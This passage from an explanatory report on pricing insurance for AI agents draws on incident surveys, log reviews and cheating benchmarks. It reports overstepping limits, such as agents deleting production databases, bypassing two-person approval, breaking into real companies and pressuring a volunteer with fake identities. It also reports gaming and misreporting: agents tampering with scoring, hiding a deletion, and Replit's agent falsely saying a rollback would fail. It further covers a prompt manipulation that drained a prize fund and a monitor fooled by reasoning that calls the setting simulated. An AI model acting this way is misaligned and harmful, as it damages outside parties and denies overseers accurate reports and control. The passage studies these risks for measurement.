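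With that many respondents, random sampling error is only about two percentage points. The wording is a bigger problem. RSA defined neither "AI agent" nor "security incident", and its chief executive, Greg Nelson, told Hinton that some respondents may have counted a misused chatbot. The question also set no time limit. If these organizations had used agents for one year on average, 40.7% would correspond to about 0.52 incidents per organization per year, assuming incidents arrive independently and at a steady rate. If they had used agents for three years, the rate would be 0.17.

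The share of organizations reporting an incident rose from 19% among those with fewer than 100 agents to 65% among those with more than 10,000. Under the same assumption, the largest organizations had about five times as many incidents with at least 100 times as many agents, so their incidents per agent were at least 20 times lower. An insurer that charged a fixed amount per agent would overcharge these organizations, unless they notice a smaller share of their incidents.

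In the survey, 49% of leaders who were extremely confident that they could find every agent in their organization reported an incident, compared with 17% of the least confident. RSA suggests that companies may have improved their controls after an incident, or that their confidence may be misplaced. Confident companies could also be better at detecting incidents. If half of each group had incidents, and the confident group noticed 98% of them while the other noticed 34%, the survey would show the same percentages. An insurer that raised premiums for confident companies could then be penalizing the ones that look hardest for incidents. Underwriters could avoid this by following Nelson's advice to "ask for evidence instead of ratings." He suggests an inventory of agents with named owners, activity logs, and a tested time for cutting off an agent's access.

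Among surveyed organizations that had an identity-related incident, 26% of those with an agent incident reported losses above $10 million, compared with 8% of those without one. But the loss figure covers every kind of incident the respondent selected, and Nelson said none of it can be tied to an agent. Adjusting for the number of agents narrows the gap to 21% versus 9%, and the gap nearly disappears at organizations with fewer than 100 agents.

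Other surveys give higher figures:

- IRONSCALES (2026), an email security company, reports agent-related security incidents at 77% of organizations in the past year.
- *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach* covers a 2026 survey by FusionAuth, which sells identity software. In it, 65% of respondents had a confirmed incident related to AI and identity in the past 12 months, and another 23% had a near miss.
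- Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports a survey by the research firm EMA that asked about agents going beyond their intended scope, which need not cause any harm.

IRONSCALES found that 77% of companies had an incident in the past year, while RSA found that only 40.7% had ever had one. Within one group of companies, the share that has ever had an incident must be at least as high as the share that had one in the past year, so these results show how much the answer depends on who is surveyed and what counts as an incident. None of these figures is a claim frequency. The imaginary insurer with 1,000 policies expected 20 claims a year, whereas 77% would mean at least 770 incidents, most of which would presumably cost too little to claim for, if they cost anything.

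### What makes up the cost

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. Salangsang (2026) writes in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that the backups were also deleted and that the most recent surviving copy was three months old. The agent had used an access token with more permissions than it needed. Salangsang gives no dollar figure for the loss, but much of the cost would come from the three months of missing data.

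Suppose a similar company takes in 500 records a day, and a clerk paid $30 an hour needs four minutes to re-create each one. Replacing 90 days of records takes 3,000 hours and costs $90,000, but a backup from the day before reduces the cost to $1,000. These figures exclude lost business, technical help and refunds to customers, and some records may be impossible to re-create. The agent makes the same mistake in both cases, so an insurer can learn more about severity by asking where the client's backups are and how old they are than by asking which model the client uses.

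What an agent tells its owner after an incident can also affect the cost. According to agentrisk, Replit's agent deleted a customer's database and told him that a rollback would not work, but he tried one and it succeeded. A customer who believed the agent might have paid to rebuild data that a rollback could restore.

In other cases most of the cost falls on outsiders. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug in 2025, bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes. It took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service had never dealt with the agent. If their insurance paid for lost income only after the first eight hours, claims would cover about five of the 13 hours, and an estimate based on those claims would miss the first eight.

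Exact costs are easiest to find when an agent gives money away. Freysa, an agent in a public contest, controlled a cryptocurrency prize fund and was instructed never to release it. After 481 failed attempts by other players, one player persuaded it that its payment function was for receiving money, and it paid out $47,316. The amount is known because the transfer was on a public ledger. An insurer that averaged only the incidents with exact costs would learn mostly about thefts like this one, and very little about downtime or lost data.

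### Why claims miss many agent losses

Claims files should contain the costs that public reports lack, but many agent losses never become claims. Salangsang notes that cyber policies are written on the assumption that there is an intruder, so a company may not be covered when its own agent deletes records using valid credentials. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) compares seven types of insurance with 15 AI risks and finds that policies rarely cover an agent's own actions without a clear security failure. Claims data will therefore understate overreach more than hijacking, and a low count of overreach claims may be due more to policy wording than to safe agents.

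Policy limits distort the recorded sizes of the claims that insurers do pay. Salangsang gives the example of a company whose $5 million cyber policy pays at most $500,000 for an AI claim. A $600,000 loss and a $6 million loss would both appear in the insurer's payments as $500,000. An actuary who fitted a severity curve to those payments would find no heavy tail, even if the actual losses had one. Insurers can correct this by recording the full loss as well as the payment, but only if the client measures the loss.

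Insurers also have to agree on what counts as an AI loss. The engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million after a video call in which everyone except the victim was synthetic. Insurers could put that loss in the same category as the PocketOS deletion in a claims report, although at Arup a deceived employee, not an agent, sent the money. The FBI's figure of $893 million for US fraud losses enabled by AI in 2025, which Salangsang cites, is similarly broad. To price coverage for agents, an insurer would need to know for each claim whether an agent acted, whose agent it was, and whether an attacker directed it. Allianz's finding that most insurers cannot yet track AI losses suggests that few claims record even whether an agent acted.

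### Correcting the counts

Some errors in the public record are fairly easy to correct. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates. Without this step, their count would have been 24% too high. The OECD's monitor is especially prone to duplicates because it attaches articles to an event for only four days, and its software is likely to treat later ones as separate events. Searches can also miss incidents that are in a database. Wang and colleagues found 695 incidents in two databases, using a broad definition of agents that includes some chatbots. They then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, and 23 qualified. That implies the search missed about 230 incidents, which is a sound correction because the sample was random.

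Reporting delay is harder to allow for. *The CASE Framework* (2026) dates 62 documented agent failures: 5 in 2023, 9 in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 11 in the first seven months of 2026. The 2026 count is half the 22 or so expected at the 2025 pace, even though the use of agents was growing quickly. Reporting delay could explain the whole drop if only half of the failures from those seven months had become public when the researchers looked. Insurers deal with the same problem in claims by measuring how many arrive one, two or three years late and scaling up recent counts to match. Researchers could do this with AIID, which stores the date of each incident and of each report, but agents have not been in wide use long enough to show how long the longest delays are.

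For incidents that are in no database, statisticians can use the overlap between two lists, a method called capture-recapture that biologists developed to count animals. Wang and colleagues compared AIID with AIAAIC, another public repository of AI incidents. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, AIAAIC had 20 and AIID had 16, with six in both, so the two lists together contain 30. AIID caught six of AIAAIC's 20, or 30%. If it caught 30% of all such incidents, its 16 imply a total of

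N = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

This estimate implies that 23 incidents are missing from both lists, so the insurer should multiply the visible count by about 1.8. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on only six matches. Four matches would have given a total of 80 incidents, and eight would have given 40.

The method also assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Both lists rely on the press, so well-known incidents tend to appear on both and obscure ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low. If a company quietly restores a deleted database, the incident has no chance of appearing on either list, and the overlap between them cannot be used to count it. Kumar and colleagues make this point about their own duplicates. The figure of 53 is at best an estimate of how many agent incidents became public.

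Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the database's maintainers have to find the report and judge it to be within scope. If 80% of incidents pass each step, 26% reach the database, and 30 entries represent about 115 incidents. If half pass each step, fewer than 2% reach it, and 30 entries represent 1,920. Nobody has measured these rates for agents, and new laws will not provide them soon. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found only narrow reporting duties in the EU, California and, from 2027, New York, and the EU and California rules do not require authorities to publish the reports.

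An analyst who doesn't know what share of events goes unreported can still work out how wrong an estimate could be. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds that widen as that share grows. For example, 24% of the records in Kumar and colleagues' main sample involved harm. If those records were half of all events of this kind, the true share involving harm could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the missing events caused harm, to 62%, if all of them did. If the records were a tenth of all events, the range would be 2% to 92%.

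Multiplying the count by a single factor also ignores that some kinds of incidents are more likely to become public than others. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to favor sudden, dramatic harm to vocal, English-speaking victims, and the OECD paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* documents that press attention moves between subjects. Suppose agents cause 900 incidents that cost $10,000 each and 100 that cost $1 million each, and that 2% of the small ones and half of the large ones become public. The public record then contains 68 incidents with a mean cost of $738,000, while the true figures are 1,000 and $109,000. The record understates frequency by a factor of about 15 and overstates severity by a factor of about 7. These errors partly cancel in the total cost, which is $50 million in the public record and $109 million in reality. They cancel less for an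 insurer that pays at most $50,000 per incident, which would owe $14 million but would expect to owe $2.7 million if it relied on the public record.

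## Agent logs with a known number of runs

Public reports show that agents cause incidents, but not how many agents ran without one. A company that logs every run can search the logs for incidents and divide the number it finds by the number of runs in which an incident could have happened. This is the closest thing to a true frequency for agents. It is still an estimate, because the search can miss incidents and the runs may differ from the ones an insurer would cover.

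### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

The main published example is Anthropic's July 2026 review of its cybersecurity tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, counting one incident for each organization the models broke into. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

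The estimated frequency is

3 / 141,006 ≈ 0.000021, or 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs.

Three is a small count, and another 141,006 runs under the same conditions might have produced one incident or six. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is μ, the probability of exactly k incidents is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

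An actuary finds the exact 95% interval by looking for the values of μ at which a count of three becomes implausible. The chance of three or more incidents is 2.5% at μ = 0.62, and the chance of three or fewer is 2.5% at μ = 8.77. Dividing both values of μ by 141,006 gives a range of about 0.4 to 6.2 incidents per 100,000 runs.

A client with 50,000 similar runs a year could expect between 0.2 and 3.1 incidents a year. At $150,000 each, the expected yearly loss could be from $33,000 to $466,000.

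### When a log shows no incidents

Many companies that apply for cover will have logs with no incidents. If the true rate is λ per run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is e^(−nλ). That chance falls to 5% when nλ is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n (the rule of three).

A company with 5,000 clean runs therefore has an upper limit of 60 incidents per 100,000 runs, which is 28 times the rate in Anthropic's tests. If its true rate were the same as Anthropic's, it would have a 90% chance of no incidents in 5,000 runs, so an underwriter should give very little credit for such a record. The company would need 300,000 clean runs to show that its rate is below 1 in 100,000.

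Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports on tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's own coding agents over five months. The runs produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. If there were 20 million runs, the rule of three puts the rate of top-level alerts below 0.015 per 100,000 runs. That limit applies only to alerts, and OpenAI could not yet measure with confidence how many cases its monitoring missed.

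### Combining a log with an earlier estimate

An underwriter usually has some view of the rate before seeing a log. Suppose that view is 10 incidents per 100,000 runs, and the underwriter trusts it about as much as a log with 2 incidents in 20,000 runs. A gamma distribution can describe this uncertainty about the rate, and it makes the update easy when the incident counts are Poisson. The underwriter adds the new incidents to the old ones and the new runs to the old ones:

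(2 + 3) / (20,000 + 141,006) = 5 / 161,006, or 3.1 per 100,000 runs.

The 95% range for the revised rate is 1.0 to 6.4 per 100,000 runs. Bühlmann's credibility formula gives the same revised rate, with runs in place of policy-years and K equal to 20,000, and it assigns Anthropic's log a weight of 0.88. An underwriter who held the same starting view ten times as firmly, as if it came from 20 incidents in 200,000 runs, would get a revised rate of 6.7 per 100,000.

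Uncertainty about the incident rate also makes bad years more likely. A client that plans 100,000 similar runs should expect 3.1 incidents. If the insurer knew the rate exactly, the chance of ten or more would be about 0.14%. Using the gamma distribution to account for uncertainty in the rate raises that chance to about 1.25%, nearly nine times as high, but leaves the average loss unchanged.

### Runs that fail together

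All of these intervals are too narrow, because they treat each run as a separate chance for an incident. Four of the six affected runs in Anthropic's review hit the same organization. A single misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner about internet access also lay behind all three incidents. The result depends on which of these an analyst counts:

| What the analyst counts | Number | Rate per 100,000 runs | 95% interval |
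|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a break-in | 6 | 4.3 | 1.6 to 9.3 |
| Organizations broken into | 3 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 |
| Misunderstandings about internet access | 1 | 0.7 | 0.02 to 4.0 |

For the last row, runs are probably the wrong denominator. A connection left open in a test environment affects every run there, so the independent unit may be the environment. If the 141,006 runs took place in 100 separately configured environments and one was faulty, the estimated rate would be 1% of environments, with an interval from about 0.03% to 5.6%. The upper end of that interval is 220 times the lower end, compared with 14 times for three independent incidents.

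An insurer that chooses the wrong unit can get the average incident rate right and still be badly wrong about its claims. For example, an insurer might have 1,000 clients that each make 100,000 runs a year in a separate environment, with an average of 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs. If runs are independent, about 88% of the clients will have at least one incident in a year. But if 1% of the environments are faulty, and agents cause 210 incidents per 100,000 runs in those and none elsewhere, the insurer should still expect 2,100 incidents, all at about ten clients. If its policies treat incidents with the same cause as one claim, it will pay about ten claims instead of 2,100.

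Real runs probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians handle partial dependence by multiplying the variance by a "design effect":

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of runs per environment and ρ is the correlation between two runs in the same environment. With 100 environments of equal size, m is 1,410. Suppose an incident in one run raises the chance of an incident in any other run in the same environment from 1 in 47,000 to 1 in 1,000. Then ρ is only about 0.001, but the variance is 2.4 times as large because each environment has so many runs. The 141,006 runs therefore contain as much information as about 58,500 independent ones.

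Runs can also influence each other directly. During one of the Opus 4.7 attacks, the model found user accounts on the victim's system with addresses such as "ctf@example.com", and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them there. (CTF stands for capture the flag, the kind of hacking exercise the models were doing.) The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes something similar in the institute's own tests in late July 2026. An agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts.

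The same caution applies when adding up disclosures from different companies, because they may not be independent signs of a common problem. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a testing partner had seen an OpenAI model break into a real website. Meta then said one of its models had hacked another company after a testing partner's error, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by Irregular, the partner that ran the Anthropic and OpenAI tests, attributes the disclosures that followed Anthropic's to the same underlying issue. In one test scenario, Irregular's engineers had given a fictional company a name that matched a real domain, and models from several developers attacked it. The website's security was so weak that Irregular thinks most leading models could have broken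 in.

A single scenario can't explain all the incidents, since Anthropic's three came from three different scenarios. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) also covers the Hugging Face intrusion and a test of the Kimi model, neither of which involved Irregular, and argues for looking at four labs and several testing arrangements, in which different controls failed. The right count depends on what the insurer covers. An insurer of Irregular would count a faulty scenario once, however many developers used it. An insurer of AI developers would count the developers that had a loss, and would also have to allow for the chance that one supplier causes several of those losses.

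### Incidents missing from the count

A log search can miscount both incidents and runs. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, from January 2026, because it left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the omission in August while assembling records for an outside reviewer. Four incidents in 141,006 runs would be 2.8 per 100,000, but the true rate is lower because the omitted transcripts add runs as well as an incident.

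Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. Four in 481 million is 0.8 per 100 million transcripts, about 3,400 times lower than the earlier rate of 2.8 per 100,000. The larger set includes training exercises, many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and logs of subagents, which may record only part of a run. Many of those transcripts probably add very little exposure to this kind of break-in. A developer that wanted to look safe could report the larger denominator without stating anything false, so an underwriter needs to know which runs had a path to an outside system.

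The wider search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it works, but four is a small sample. A search that caught only 47% of incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. At that detection rate, finding four incidents would imply a total of about eight or nine.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead whoever reviews the log. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the reasoning described the surroundings as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. An insurer could estimate how many incidents a client's search misses by asking the client to plant realistic ones in its logs. If the search finds 40 of 50, the insurer can divide later counts by 0.8.

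Many companies will review only some of their logs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's automated reviews of tests had generally covered a sample of transcripts. If Anthropic had drawn a random 10% of the 141,006 runs, the sample would have had a 53% chance of containing none of the six affected runs. The rule of three would then still have given a valid upper limit of 21 per 100,000 runs, but only if n was the 14,100 runs reviewed.

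Logs matter even more when victims don't notice an intrusion, as happened in Anthropic's case. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the incidents held the main evidence and looked at it only after an unrelated event. An insurer that covers the agent's operator can require access to the logs as a condition of the policy, but one that covers the victim cannot.

### Why test runs differ from customers' runs

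Anthropic ran the models in its tests without the safeguards on its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. It later tested the first three incidents against the automated check that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and found that the check would have stopped two of them. A simple adjustment would therefore cut the rate by two-thirds, to 0.7 per 100,000 runs. But with only three cases, the 95% interval for the share of incidents that would get past the check is about 1% to 91%, so the adjustment is at least as uncertain as the rate itself.

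The testers had also told the models to break into computers, which few customers ask for. But customers' agents often hold real passwords and read material from strangers, so they can cause losses in ways these tests did not cover.

AISI's results show how much the rate can depend on the set-up. AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, but did not tell them how they could use that access. In 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. That is about 1,900 times the share of affected runs in Anthropic's review, but Anthropic counted successful break-ins, while AISI counted attempts and found no resulting real-world harm. In the most serious attempt, an agent created fake identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, and the volunteer refused.

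The rate also varied by model. AISI found such actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs with five other models. For those five models together, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 7%. These comparisons are shaky. AISI says that its 19 recorded actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The GPT-5.6 Sol run was not independent either, because its agent used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

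Whether an agent can complete its task as intended may be a better guide to risk than the number of runs. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent could not. Opus 4.7 had failed against its assigned target, the research model's target had shut down after 24 hours, and an early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target. The Opus 4.6 model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it, and it tried seven more times. AISI's agents also sometimes had instructions that made the exercise seem impossible within the rules, although some broke the rules even when they had what they needed.

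If most incidents begin when an agent's task is blocked, an insurer should count blocked runs. Suppose 1% of Anthropic's runs, or 1,410, were blocked and all three incidents in its July count arose in those runs. The rate would be 213 per 100,000 blocked runs. A client whose agents were blocked in 5% of runs would have five times the incident rate of Anthropic's tests, before any allowance for safeguards. Clients could reduce the risk with little effort by giving agents a way to stop and report failure. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from shortly after its target went down and gave the model this option, the model took it every time.

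Runs also vary widely in length. The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, meaning one stretch of work before the agent stops or the user steps in, lasts about 45 seconds. If risk grows in proportion to working time, one 20-hour run carries as much risk as 1,600 such turns, and a rate of 2.1 per 100,000 long runs becomes 2.1 per 160 million turns. Even that may overstate the risk of short tasks, because Irregular found that incidents usually happened late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

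The July rate comes from tests run under conditions that have since changed. Anthropic now asks testing partners to block internet access by default, check the environment before each test, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitor runs as they happen. If these changes work, the July rate is too high for the same tests today.

### Usage data for customers' agents

To apply a rate per run, an insurer has to know how many runs its clients' agents make. Anthropic's autonomy study, published in February 2026, is one of the few public sources on how customers use agents. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) from the service that lets other companies build on Claude. Nearly half were for software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared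 to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

Anthropic cannot reliably group these calls into runs, so an insurer combining the study with the July review would have to guess how many calls a run takes. A rate of 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs is 2.1 per 5 million calls if a run takes 50 calls, but 2.1 per 50 million if it takes 500.

For deleted data or mistaken payments, the number of irreversible calls may be a better measure of exposure than the total number of calls. A client whose agents make 10 million calls a year would make about 80,000 irreversible ones at the sample's average of 0.8%. If 4% of its calls were irreversible, it would make 400,000 and could reasonably pay more. The average is rough because Claude classified the calls, some of the actions may have been simulated, and Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the results later.

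Supervision also changes over time. New Claude Code users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who have run 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. A client's unsupervised exposure can therefore double while its number of runs stays the same. An insurer that asked about supervision only when it wrote the policy would miss the increase.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to a rate of harm among customers. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced users' approval of each action with an automated check as the default on several plans. It compared the two using sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the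 automated check.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they can't be converted to a frequency without the share of all sessions that Anthropic flagged. The manual figure would mean 6.3 harmful sessions per 100,000 if Anthropic flagged 1 session in 1,000, and 63 if it flagged 1 in 100. Harmful sessions that it failed to flag would raise either number. Differences in flagging could also distort the comparison between the two modes. If Anthropic's systems flagged harmless sessions more readily when the automated check was on, the share with serious harm would be lower in that group even if the check prevented nothing.

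## Tests of agents before they are deployed

Logs are little help when an agent is new or its owner has just replaced its model, but an insurer can test the agent instead. Trout and colleagues propose using scores from performance tests as "quasi-actuarial data" in pricing. They compare this to penetration testing, in which hired hackers try to break into a client's network. A performance test gives the agent realistic tasks and counts its failures, which suggests how often it will fail in use. In an adversarial test, or red teaming, people try to make the agent do harm, which gives some idea of how bad a failure could be. Zhu is more cautious and writes that developers' evaluations "do not constitute actuarial loss experience" but help insurers understand how losses could happen.

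### From a failure rate to an expected loss

A test produces a failure rate per trial. Turning that into a yearly loss takes three more numbers:

expected yearly loss = failure rate per trial × times the situation arises per year × chance that safeguards fail × cost per incident

Suppose a company's agent reads 200,000 emails a year. Testers send it 1,000 emails with hidden instructions, and it follows the instructions in 30 of them, a failure rate of 3%. Other safeguards stop nine out of ten of these failures, and each one that gets through costs $150,000. The expected loss depends on how many of the 200,000 emails carry an attack.

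| Share of emails carrying an attack | Attacks per year | Expected incidents per year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | 0.6 | $90,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.06 | $9,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 0.006 | $900 |

The 95% interval for the failure rate is 2.0% to 4.3%, a range of about a factor of two. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of 100, and more testing would not narrow that gap, because criminals decide how many attacks to send. The insurer could scan the client's incoming mail for hidden instructions, but if the bottom row is right, a full year of mail would contain only about two of them.

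For overreach, the client's own records are more useful. During a pilot, the client can count blocked tasks, where most of Anthropic's incidents began. Trout and colleagues also recommend chaos testing where it applies. Testers deliberately break a tool or cut a connection while the agent is working, which would measure the failure rate when tasks are blocked.

The safeguard factor can also be misestimated. A filter that stops 90% of all test attacks might stop only half of the attacks that fool the agent, especially if it runs on the same model as the agent. In the example, missing 50% of those attacks instead of 10% would multiply the expected loss by five.

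### How much agents differ

The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared cache, deleted 9,100 MB that another team was still using and did not report it. The table combines results from the tracker with others from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

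| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

If everything else in the formula stayed the same, replacing the best of these models with the worst would multiply the expected loss by almost 80. That is a much bigger difference than most early cyber insurers allowed for in their rating factors, and it is a good reason to ask which model a client uses.

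The averages don't show how the cheating was spread across scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. A client whose agent faced that situation every day would have a serious problem, while other clients would have none. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to reach 62.8%, so a client using it would find the risk harder to avoid by choosing tasks carefully. Some of the cheating would also do a client very little harm.

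*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more important ones. InternetUA cites some supporting evidence from Anthropic research in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. That is a reason to charge more for a model that cheats often, but not a basis for deciding how much more. Losses could also grow even if the rate of cheating stays flat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that more capable models may find ways of cheating that are harder to detect and more harmful.

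Test results depend heavily on the instructions the agent is given. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the baseline instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. The average pass rate was 41.5% with the cheated passes and 26.1% without them, so an insurer that relied on the higher figure would underestimate the failure rate. Strict instructions against cheating cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under them. An insurer should therefore test an agent with the client's own instructions.

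Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites 0.3% from the US standards agency NIST, for logs from a set of hacking exercises called Cybench. The two percentages have different denominators, but cheated passes are still about 15% of all baseline runs. Differences in the models may explain some of the gap, and differences in detection may explain more. NIST describes its figures as detections by its current tool, and AISI treats its estimates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

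### Putting a dollar value on an agent's actions

A failure rate gives a deleted database the same weight as a misnamed file. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes trace-economic underwriting, which estimates an expected claim from the client's circumstances and a trace, the log of an agent's actions on one task. An insurer could apply this method to logs from tests or live use.

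Software first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. Fixed rules then score the action on how hard it is to undo (α), how far the damage could spread (β), how uncertain the agent is (γ), when in the task it happens (δ), and how clearly the log would tie a loss to the agent (ε). The action's risk is

r = α × (w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε)

The weights w depend on the type of work, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Because α multiplies everything else, an action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, has a risk of zero. The score for the whole log, R, is 60% of the average action risk plus 40% of a measure of the riskiest actions, so one dangerous step can dominate. The chance of failure is p = σ(6R − 3), and the expected claim is

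L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

S is the size of the loss, D is the deductible that the client pays first, C is the policy limit, and ρ is the share of the remaining loss that the client keeps. The factor v reduces the claim when it would be hard to prove that the agent caused the loss.

In one worked example, an agent repairs a program that reads dates and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions, including six reads, have a risk of zero. Editing the program scores 0.081, and the database update, which overwrites live records without a trial run, scores 0.621. The average risk is 0.070, so

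R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

and p is 0.221. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 before any policy terms. The calculation also identifies where to intervene. The estimated chance of failure jumps from 5.9% to 22.6% at the database update, so the client could require a person's approval there.

The method ranks these actions sensibly, but the dollar amount depends on the constants 6 and −3. Changing −3 to −6 would not change the order of the logs, but it would cut the expected loss from $6,453 to about $400. Xu and colleagues suggest starting with scenario analysis and adjusting the constants as claims, near misses and confirmed failures accumulate.

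### What the pricing results can support

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks. A single price for all clients differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700. Setting prices from logs and client details reduced that error to $569.

Those errors are differences from an expected loss that the researchers defined. The simulation gave each task a hidden probability of failure, then generated most of the action scores from that probability with a little random noise. It calculated the "correct" expected loss by multiplying the same probability by the average cost for that type of work. A method that uses the action scores was therefore almost certain to do well. If real losses were ten times as large as the simulation assumes, the measured error would still be $569.

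The signal was weaker in 5,000 real coding logs, where a failed run scored higher than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The simulation does show that a flat price works badly if clients differ as much as Xu and colleagues assume. Their simulated clients' average assets at stake range from $2,000 for agents that only read to $250,000 for agents in financial operations.

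The expert audit has a similar limitation, because the reviewer's sheet already showed suggested answers, which tends to raise agreement. The reviewer accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. In the reviewed audit, the reasoning behind the loss got a full "yes" for only 53.7% of the logs and a "partial" for the rest. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the audit supports the labels but not the size of the losses. For that, they used 31 public cases, including an $812 chatbot dispute and a cyberattack projected to cost $2.3 billion. Such cases are useful for checking the range of possible losses but not the average.

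The third result concerns tail loss, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. On 1,000 real coding logs, controls triggered by the risk score cut tail loss by 72%, to $3,069, while sending 18.8% of tasks for review. Blocking whole classes of dangerous tools left it at $5,018 and affected 25.7% of tasks. This is reasonable evidence that a selective rule needs fewer reviews under the same assumptions. But the tasks in the logs had already finished, and the calculated benefit depends on assumed losses and an assumed effect of each control. The benefit would be much smaller if reviewers approved bad actions out of habit.

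An insurer could test the ranking against real claims fairly soon. Suppose the insurer with 1,000 policies scores every client before the year starts and then receives 20 independent claims. If the score were useless, the half of clients scored as riskier would have only a 2% chance of producing 15 or more of those claims. Checking the dollar amounts would take much longer if losses are heavy-tailed. Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, and they describe the results as evidence for comparing policies rather than final rates.

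### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

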